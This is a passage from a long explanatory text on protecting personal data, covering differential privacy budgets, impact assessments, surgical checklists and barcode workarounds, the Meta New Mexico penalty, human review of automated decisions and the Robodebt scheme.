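These are upper limits, and a real observer may learn much less. They also depend on how *D*′ is defined. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) uses another common definition, in which *D*′ has one record added or removed rather than changed. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε = 1 under that definition may allow an effective ε of 2 for a changed record. The limit in the example would then be 6.9% rather than 2.7%.

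Differential privacy does not require its designer to foresee an attack, whereas login keys and data labels work only against errors that somebody has defined in advance. It limits how much one person's data can change what an observer of a published figure believes about that person. This limit holds whatever the observer knows about the other people in the data, and no later analysis of the figure can weaken it.

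### Repeated releases

The hospital publishes its count every month, and the observer gains a little more evidence from each one. If each release can multiply the odds by up to e^ε, then *k* releases can multiply them by up to e^(*k*ε), the same as one release with *k* times the ε. Eight monthly counts at ε = 1 can therefore shift the odds as much as a single count at ε = 8, and the limit on the observer's belief rises from 2.7% after the first count to 97% after the eighth.

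A smaller ε only delays this. A weekly count at ε = 0.1 adds up to 5.2 over a year, which would let a belief of 1% rise to about 65%. Allowing δ to be slightly above zero gives a tighter limit on the total loss. For daily counts at ε = 0.1, the simple sum for a year is 36.5, and accepting a δ of one in a million reduces the limit to about 14, which is still too loose to be reassuring.

Organisations therefore set a *privacy budget*, a limit on total ε, and software can refuse any query that would exceed it. Some queries use less of the budget than they seem to. For example, the ε values of counts for separate departments do not add up if each person belongs to only one department, because each record then affects only one count. Once the budget runs out, the hospital has to stop publishing, or raise the budget and accept weaker protection. Somebody also has to decide which questions deserve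 a share of the budget, because software cannot determine whether a study of staff suicides matters more than a chart for the annual report.

The privacy budget covers only the releases that the organisation knows about. If the hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy each publish statistics about the same people, the privacy losses from those releases also add up, and usually nobody tracks the total.

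### Choosing ε and the unit of protection

Organisations can calculate how much protection a given ε provides, but they must use judgement to decide how much people ought to have. The US Census Bureau had to make that decision when it applied differential privacy to the 2020 census. In April 2021 it circulated trial data with a total ε of 12.2. Many users of the data wanted more accuracy, and in June the bureau chose 19.61 for the figures that states use to draw electoral districts.

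At ε = 19.61, the formula would allow an attacker's confidence in a guess about someone to rise from 1% to near certainty. That total covers a great many separate statistics, so the noise in each may still prevent real attackers from identifying people. But that has to be tested by trying such attacks, because the theoretical limit no longer rules out much.

Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish two ways to balance privacy against accuracy. Most organisations fix the privacy budget and publish the most accurate answer it permits. Others fix the accuracy they need and give up as little privacy as they can to reach it. The second approach makes sense when an important decision depends on the answer, but it makes people's protection depend on how much accuracy somebody else wants. Both approaches require weighing one group's interests against another's.

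An organisation must also choose whether the guarantee protects each person or each record. The definition above protects a person's record, but many datasets hold hundreds of records about each person. If a hospital applies the guarantee to single visits, a patient who came once is well protected, but a patient with 50 visits could have an effective ε up to 50 times as high. Protection may therefore be weakest for the patients whose histories are most sensitive.

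Google trained its language model VaultGemma, released in September 2025, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 2 and a very small δ. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, of training text, so a secret that appears in only one sequence gets the full protection, but a fact about someone that appears in hundreds of sequences gets practically none.

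Apple's documentation for its statistics on emoji use gives ε = 4 for one contribution a day, which adds up to 120 over a 30-day month. Apple says it removes identifiers so that it cannot link a user's contributions from one day to the next. If so, the simple sum greatly overstates the risk, but users then depend on Apple's handling of the data as well as on the mathematics.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines for assessing claims of differential privacy in March 2025, as SP 800-226. The guidelines treat ε and the unit of protection together, since neither means much alone, and do not prescribe a single value of ε. NIST also stresses that the guarantee depends on ordinary security. Noise in a published table does not protect the original records from a thief or a careless employee, and an error in the software that generates the noise can undermine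 the guarantee.

### Deciding whether to publish

Differential privacy suits questions about groups, but it does not help when the recipient needs to know about a particular person. The official who sent the Afghan spreadsheet wanted outsiders to confirm who the applicants were, which they could not have done from totals with noise added. Even when a question is about a group, the technique does not determine whether an organisation should answer it.

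If a study finds that smokers are more likely to develop cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium even if that smoker never took part. Differential privacy does not prevent this and was never meant to, because the insurer would have learned the same thing whether or not that smoker took part. Most people would still want the study published because the knowledge saves lives.

Statistics about a group can harm its members even when they identify no one. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in western cities, in some cases block by block, and the army used such figures to plan the forced removal of about 120,000 people. It did not need names from the census to do this. Adding differential privacy noise at ε = 1 would have changed a typical count by about one person, so the army would still have sent soldiers to the same streets.

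## Checklists, impact assessments and privacy reviews

Software can add noise to a table of block-by-block counts, but a person still has to decide whether to give the table to an army. Organisations try to make such decisions more reliable with process controls, which are fixed procedures that people must follow. A team may have to complete a checklist, write a risk assessment and get a privacy officer's signature before releasing a dataset. Hospitals have measured the effects of such procedures far better than most organisations that hold data, and their results range from nearly half as many deaths to no detectable change.

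### How a procedure is meant to help

In 1935 an experienced American test crew forgot to unlock some of the controls on a new Boeing bomber before takeoff, and the aircraft crashed. Army pilots responded by writing checklists.

A charity that is about to send its donor list to a printing firm might use a checklist. One item reminds the employee to delete the donors' phone numbers, which the printer doesn't need. The employee also has to pause to complete the checklist, and may then notice that the file is oddly large. A colleague who has to approve the transfer may question something the employee took for granted, such as whether the printer may keep the donor list afterwards. The completed checklist also serves as a record, so if donors start getting strange calls, the charity can find out what it sent and who agreed to it.

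People can complete a checklist, impact assessment or privacy review without getting its benefit. For example, a colleague who trusts the sender may sign off on a file without opening it. For this reason, safety engineers rank checklists and double checks well below designs that make an error impossible.

### An impact assessment from description to sign-off

The *data protection impact assessment* is the most elaborate process control for personal data in European law. Article 35 of the GDPR, in both its EU and UK versions, requires an organisation to carry one out before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk for people, such as large-scale use of health records or systematic monitoring of a public place.

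Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The team first writes down what data the software uses, where the data comes from, who receives it, how long they keep it and what the hospital hopes to achieve. In doing so, the team may discover that the supplier would receive the name of each patient's clinic, and would therefore learn who attends the HIV clinic.

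The team then asks whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If a text message to every patient would work nearly as well, the hospital may not need predictions. Where appropriate, the team should ask patients for their views. It must also take advice from the hospital's data protection officer, whom managers may not instruct on how to do the job.

Next, the team lists what could go wrong for patients and rates how likely and how severe each harm would be. A leak of clinic names might be unlikely but severe. A less obvious harm could arise if clinics double-booked the appointments of patients who were predicted to miss them. Those who did turn up would wait longer, and many of them might have missed earlier appointments because of illness or working hours. The team proposes a measure against each serious risk. It could remove clinic names before the supplier sees the data, and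 use the predictions only to offer patients a phone call or a lift.

Finally, managers sign the assessment. The ICO's template has spaces to record who approved the measures, who accepted the remaining risk and what the data protection officer advised. A manager may overrule the officer but has to record the reasons. If the hospital cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. It must also review the assessment if the risk changes later.

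The procedure makes somebody ask the right questions, but the answers all depend on judgement. Two teams could rate the same risk very differently, like the insurance underwriters in *Noise*, and neither can rate a harm that nobody has thought of. Timing also makes a big difference. If the hospital has already signed a contract with the supplier, the team will find it much harder to conclude that text messages would be enough.

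An assessment that traced the Afghan spreadsheet from the shared site to the outside contact would have covered the step where an official separates 150 names from a master file. Somebody could then have asked how officials did that, and whether the extract still contained the other names.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team reads out at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, check that the patient has had any antibiotics they need, and count the sponges at the end.

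*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%.

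The study had no comparison group, so other improvements during the same months could account for some of the change. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain.

Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly whether they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The death figures are compatible with anything from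 a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise. The checklist may therefore have helped a little, but the figures rule out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues had found.

One reason for the difference is that Ontario's patients were already much safer, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Another is that hospitals can adopt a checklist without really using it. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local team that trained colleagues and introduced the checklist with the researchers' help. Ontario's hospitals were acting on a government order and reported almost complete compliance, but those reports show only that somebody recorded the checklist as done.

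Compliance records can greatly overstate how much of a checklist is carried out. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose own records showed 100% compliance. On average, the teams carried out four of the 13 steps due before the incision. Worldwide, more than 4,100 hospitals had introduced the WHO checklist, but only 1,790 were actively using it, according to *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study from Chile.

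A randomised trial supports the view that the checklist works if teams use it properly. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues had surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals introduce the checklist in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

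Comparing checklist users with non-users is less informative. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, found that checklist use was associated with fewer deaths around the time of surgery but not significantly associated with infections. Well-run facilities are probably more likely both to use a checklist and to keep patients alive, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference in deaths was due to the checklist.

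### Barcodes and workarounds

Many hospitals use barcodes to check that nurses give the right drug to the right patient. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug packet, and software compares both with the doctor's order. The scanning is a process control, because it depends on the nurse doing it. The comparison is a technical safeguard, and it can reveal a mismatch even when the nurse is certain there isn't one. A surgical checklist has no equivalent safeguard, so a team can recite every item without anyone listening.

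In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010), observers watched nurses at a Boston hospital give 14,041 doses on wards with and without a barcode system. Nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without barcodes and 6.8% with them, excluding doses given at the wrong time. Errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The researchers judged which errors could have caused harm but did not measure how many patients were harmed.

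Nurses do not always scan barcodes as intended. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 kinds of workaround identified in a study of five hospitals. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on a trolley, a door frame or a ring on their belt, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. The software then confirmed that the drug matched the copied barcode, regardless of which patient was in the bed. Nurses also overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medications they recorded.

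Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes of these workarounds, and most had little to do with laziness. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries ran out, the wireless signal failed and some drugs arrived without a barcode. A nurse with a patient in pain and a dead scanner has a good reason to work around the system. The workarounds were violations in James Reason's sense, but reprimanding nurses would not have fixed the problems that led to them.

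The two studies are compatible, because barcodes can prevent many errors overall even if nurses sometimes bypass them. But each workaround removes the check for that dose while leaving a record that the check took place. A manager who looks only at the scanning rate would see a perfect score on a ward where every nurse scans copied barcodes from a belt.

### From operating theatres to data

A surgical team repeats much the same sequence several times a week, with everybody in one room, and learns within days whether the patient has recovered. Some data work is similar. Closing departing employees' accounts, deleting records on schedule and sending a file outside the organisation all involve known steps that people forget, so a short checklist is likely to help, as it does for pilots. A checklist won't settle a different sort of question, such as whether a hospital should predict missed appointments.

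Organisations get much weaker feedback on disclosures of personal data than hospitals get on operations, and no research on privacy reviews is as good as the Norwegian trial, so no one can say with much confidence how many breaches an impact assessment prevents. The hospital studies are still good evidence that completion rates are a poor measure of whether a procedure works. An organisation would learn more by watching a sample of reviews, as Levy and colleagues watched operations, and by counting how often a review changed what a team did.

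### Privacy officers and symbolic compliance

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, law professors at Berkeley, found that privacy staff can have real influence. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. Many of those in the United States and Germany were senior people whom top executives listened to, and they placed privacy specialists inside the teams that built products. They considered what customers would expect as well as what the law required.

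Bamberger and Mulligan argue that American privacy officers were influential partly because the law was vague. Nobody could be sure what the regulator would punish next, so companies needed someone to judge what was likely to be acceptable. In countries where the rules were detailed and required a lot of filing, such as France and Spain, officers tended to spend more of their time on the filing. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, more exact rules could make privacy reviews worse.

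In *Working Law* (2016), a book about discrimination in American workplaces, the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how organisations can satisfy a vague law without achieving its aim. She called this *symbolic compliance*. The law forbids employers to discriminate but is unclear about what they must do. Employers respond with visible structures such as a written policy and a complaints procedure, and the staff who run these structures come to treat the law as a risk of being sued. Other employers copy the structures, and eventually judges accept them as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they work.

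The legal scholar Ari Waldman has argued that the same thing is happening to privacy. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff in the technology industry. Many reduced privacy to a notice, a consent box or encryption. Staff treated impact assessments as forms to fill in, and often considered the company's risk of a fine rather than the risk to its users. Reviews like these are also the easiest to automate, as Meta has begun to do with many of its own.

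These researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and such officers have good reason to describe their work as important. Waldman also interviewed the people whose designs the officers were supposed to influence. Both accounts could be true of a single company, where the privacy officer advises the chief executive while engineers merely tick boxes on a form. Waldman's interviews are better evidence of whether privacy work affects the product, although interviews cannot establish how common either pattern is.

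Edelman's argument also casts some doubt on the credit the ICO gave the Ministry of Defence for having policies and processes before the Afghan breach. Edelman thought judges had stopped asking employers whether their policies could work, and the same question applies to the Ministry's.

### What employees admit

If people can complete any procedure without thinking, how carefully they handle data depends largely on what their colleagues treat as normal. In a survey of more than 5,600 workers by CEB, an information services firm, 28% of employees in the average company agreed that they behaved poorly with private data. FM magazine's *How a company's culture can limit data breaches* (2016) reports that the figure was 21.9% where employees knew what to do, 13.1% where there were access controls and 3.6% in teams with a strong privacy climate. CEB defined these as teams where colleagues reinforce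 good habits and talk about privacy as part of the job.

Culture comes well ahead of both training and technical controls in these figures, but employees were reporting on their own behaviour. Admitting to bad habits is more embarrassing in a team that takes privacy seriously, so some of the difference may be in what people were willing to say. Employees also could not report errors they did not know they were making. The official who emailed the Afghan spreadsheet, for example, might honestly have reported good behaviour that same afternoon. It is also possible that careful people create a good team climate, rather than the climate making people careful.

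The finding about the reasons for bad behaviour is more believable. Privacy managers mostly blamed a lack of awareness, but 45% of employees said that deliberate, well-meaning behaviour had played a part in violations they had seen or been involved in, which CEB called "rationalised noncompliance". Employees had less reason to invent this, since it reflects badly on them and their colleagues, and it fits what Koppel and colleagues saw on the wards. More training would do little for an employee who knows the rule and breaks it to get the work done.

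Later surveys have the same weakness. IESE Insight's *Why your biggest cybersecurity risk isn't technology* describes a questionnaire that researchers gave to more than 1,000 employees, and a year later to another 1,400 or more. Scores rose slightly on all ten aspects of privacy culture, but the rise could be due to differences in who answered each time. Company leaders scored lower than operational staff in both years, which is a problem for the common advice that leaders should set the culture.

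### Learning from misdirected emails

The *Case Study* by OVIC, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, describes how one large government organisation tried to learn from its errors. The organisation sends over 1.2 million emails a year and reported 78 privacy incidents in 2024–25. In 32 of them an email went to the wrong address or person, and in 13 an email had the wrong attachment.

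That is about one reported email error for every 27,000 messages, and telling staff to be careful would probably not reduce the rate much. The organisation instead looked at how the errors arose. Some employees had several case files open and pasted an address from the wrong one. Others relied on their own address books or the email program's suggestions instead of the main database. Sometimes the database itself was out of date because nobody had entered a change of address. Wrong attachments arose because staff routinely downloaded a document, saved it to their desktop and attached it by hand.

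These causes need different remedies. If an employee correctly copies an old address from the database, checking it against the same database won't catch the error, so somebody has to keep the records current. A system that attached documents directly from the case file would remove the desktop step and prevent many of the wrong attachments. OVIC also suggests software that compares the recipient's address with the person named in the email, much like a barcode check. The organisation could not have chosen sensibly among these measures without a collection of incidents to study.

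Error reports depend on staff admitting to mistakes, and the organisation found that some employees did not feel safe speaking up. If staff reported only one email error in ten, the true rate would be one in 2,700. A rise in reports may therefore mean that trust is improving, while a fall could mean fewer errors or less willingness to report them. OVIC recommends automatic detection alongside self-reporting, which would help to distinguish these explanations. OVIC gives no figures on whether errors fell afterwards, so the case is better evidence of what causes errors than of how to reduce them.

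An essay published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that organisations should investigate privacy incidents as thoroughly as aviation authorities investigate crashes. Investigators would trace an error from the wording of a privacy policy, through the managers and lawyers who interpreted it, to the code that broke it. This could reveal misunderstandings between lawyers and developers. But air crash investigators are usually independent of the airline, whereas the Ministry of Defence led the investigation of its own Afghan breach. In a separate case, OVIC decided against further action partly because of the organisation's self-assessment.

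### When a company does not want to comply

Tools, training and honest reporting all depend on an organisation wanting to treat data properly. In autumn 2026, a New Mexico court dealt with a company whose employees, according to the judge, had understood the problem and warned about it.

The case arose from a personality quiz on Facebook that harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles, which the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica then used to target advertisements (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). New Mexico sued in 2021. On 25 September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders had been misleading (Knauth and Jones, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, 2026). Some of the statements were about hate speech and misinformation. But the largest group of violations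 concerned Meta's promises after the scandal to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who misused data and notify everyone affected (Hendricks, *Potential $219 billion penalty*, 2026).

Judge Francis Mathew found that the company kept making promises after employees had warned that it could not keep them. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), the company had notified users about only two apps out of thousands. The judge also quoted a private email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that users should have a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". A former employee had told the jury that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost weakened the investigation of apps (Law360, *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*).

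Facebook's leaked 2021 document about its data systems suggests that the company was also partly unable to keep its promises, and better tools might have helped it keep more of them. But the company continued to make promises despite its employees' warnings, and making a promise it knows it can't keep is not a technical fault. Facebook also had procedures, at least towards the end. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, required it to carry out a privacy review before every new product.

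On 21 October Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, plus 15% annual interest until it pays. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or about $219.5 billion in total. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion. Its lawyers argue that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm, and that a penalty this large would breach constitutional limits on fines. Meta calls the case a tax on speech, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). It plans to appeal and says it is confident of winning.

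Meta has a strong argument against the size of the penalty. The jury counted almost 43.9 million violations in a state of about 2.1 million people by multiplying the number of statements by their potential audience. Legal experts told Knauth and Jones that this method was open to challenge, and one asked how many times the same company could dupe a single person. An appeal court could cut the penalty heavily for that reason and still accept that the statements were misleading.

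It is harder to say whether such penalties make companies more willing to comply. The state's lawyers had argued that only a sum large enough to affect Meta's share price would change its behaviour. The shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, though investors were also waiting for quarterly results that day. Inserra (2026) argues in *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty* that the safest response for platforms is to promise less and take down more of what users post. The worry about promises applies to privacy too, since a court can hold a company to very little if its promise is vague.

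Companies may also conclude that written warnings are dangerous. An impact assessment that records a data protection officer's objection, and a manager's decision to overrule it, is useful to a court because it shows who knew what. A company that fears this can keep its assessments bland. New Mexico has asked for an independent monitor, who could examine what Meta does with data without relying on the company's paperwork, but Mathew postponed a decision on the request until both sides had filed further arguments.

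## People who check automated decisions

Most checklists and privacy reviews have people check other people's work, but organisations also ask people to check the work of software. A bank employee may have to confirm a refusal that a credit model recommends, or a benefits officer may look through files that a fraud model has flagged. *Human oversight* means any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop an automated system, and many laws now require it.

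Human review of automated decisions is meant to combine a machine's consistency with a person's ability to notice an unusual case, but reviewers miss many of the errors they are there to catch. Psychologists have understood the reasons since the 1980s.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, but designers make errors too, and these become part of the system. Designers also automate only the parts they know how to specify. They leave the rest to operators, who usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

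Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but one who has only watched for a year may overshoot and have to correct. When the readings swing, that operator can't tell whether the plant is faulty or their own adjustments were clumsy. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job needs more skill than normal.

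The operator also lacks information. Bainbridge noted that manual operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to develop that understanding.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace continuous monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

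An organisation may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check them. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task".

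Office reviewers usually have more time than operators in a chemical plant. They have hours or days, and can check the software by working out a benefit payment by hand. Bainbridge's argument applies fully to a statistical model that combines hundreds of factors, because no reviewer can redo that calculation. The point about lost skills applies to both kinds of software. Officers who have only ever approved figures on a screen may be less able to sense that one is wrong than predecessors who calculated payments themselves. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that later operators would never acquire.

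Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators, and designing systems so that their failures are obvious. Operators get the least practice on very reliable systems, so those systems may need the most spending on training, even when the organisation automated to save on staff.

### Variation as an asset

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), by the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, extends the argument to training, procedures and design. All three are meant to make people behave more predictably, because engineers tend to see variation in how people work as a source of error. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the same variation keeps systems running. Designers plan for work as they imagine it, and staff adjust when the actual work differs.

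One example is a patient monitor that did not suit heart surgery. Before each operation, staff followed an elaborate routine to assign channels and rearrange the display, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. If a hospital had insisted on the standard settings, its staff would have worked more uniformly but had a worse view of the patient's blood pressure.

This is a useful challenge to rankings that favour the safeguards least dependent on people. But Hollnagel and Dekker offer examples rather than measurements, and staff who are free to adapt can also adapt badly. The nurses who scanned copied barcodes were making up for faulty equipment too, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made worse decisions than it did. An organisation has to find out which adaptations help. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking staff questions such as "What is the stupidest thing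 we're asking you to do?"

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong.

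One reason people miss errors in automated decisions is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Time pressure may also matter, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier studies of its effect had conflicting results.

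People who check automated decisions can make more errors when the system is better. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

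Relying on an accurate system can be reasonable. Suppose a model is right in 98 cases out of 100. A reviewer who approves every decision without reading the files will also be right in 98. A conscientious reviewer who catches one of the two errors but wrongly overrules three correct decisions will be right in only 96, and will therefore look worse if reviewers are judged by accuracy alone.

It is less certain how strongly the bias affects professionals in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, whereas all four that did not find the bias tested experts on work like their own. The bias may therefore be weaker among people who care about the outcome. However, an official with a daily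 quota of files has much the same incentive to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

### People and AI together

Reviewers could still be worthwhile if people and machines tend to make different errors and can correct each other's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the results concern the kind of arrangement that oversight laws are written for.

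The results depended on the task. When people chose between fixed options, the combination performed 0.27 worse than the better of the two. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it performed 0.19 better. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together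 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion over the machine's.

The loss persists with generative AI, although there was some reason to think it might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from just 171 comparisons, because most studies did not test the AI on its own. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may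 be wrong.

Combinations of people and AI did better in the new analysis when each handled different parts of a task. That is only a correlation, but an experiment on fact-checking supports it. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) describes the economist Alex Moehring's disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. In the fact-checking study, which Moehring did with Nikhil Agarwal and Alexander Wolitzky, people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI settle the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people.

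Dividing the work like this brings back Bainbridge's problem, because people would see only the hard cases and get no practice on ordinary ones. It also leaves nobody to catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

These averages do not settle whether oversight is worthwhile. Researchers can pick the better of the two after seeing the results, but an organisation often has to choose before it knows which is better. It may also accept slightly lower average accuracy if reviewers prevent a few disastrous errors, which would have little effect on an average over ordinary cases. The experiments do undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes its decisions more accurate.

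### Robodebt

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, had long compared the income that recipients reported with tax records. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* explains that staff used to check each mismatch by hand. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, software calculated the debt without this check, and recipients had to prove it wrong.

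Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for the year. The software could divide that total by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stops work to study, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings in them. The average is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software will calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though the student owes nothing.

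Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Recipients could correct the figures, but they might need payslips from as far back as 2010. The letters left out the compliance helpline number, and the online portal was hard to use.

The old checks had been slow. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the government aimed to raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year. At about 20,000 cases a week, spending an hour checking each one would have required more than 570 full-time staff.

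The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and began refunding the money in 2020.

A royal commission found in July 2023 that income averaging, as the Robodebt scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

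The lack of checks explains how the scheme hurt so many people, but not why it lasted four years, because several people did spot the error. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging would be unlawful. From 2017, tribunal members said the same when individual recipients appealed, but the department neither challenged those rulings nor changed the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing such rulings to senior officials' attention, and better ways for frontline staff to give feedback.

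Some officials also hid what they knew. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

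In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement that adds A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the robodebt scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the debts it raised.

If staff had checked the debts by asking employers for fortnightly pay records, they would have found that many did not exist. Checking only that the software had divided by 26 correctly would not have helped, because nearly all of the debts would have passed.

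### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model, trained on past applications, to give each application a risk score, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

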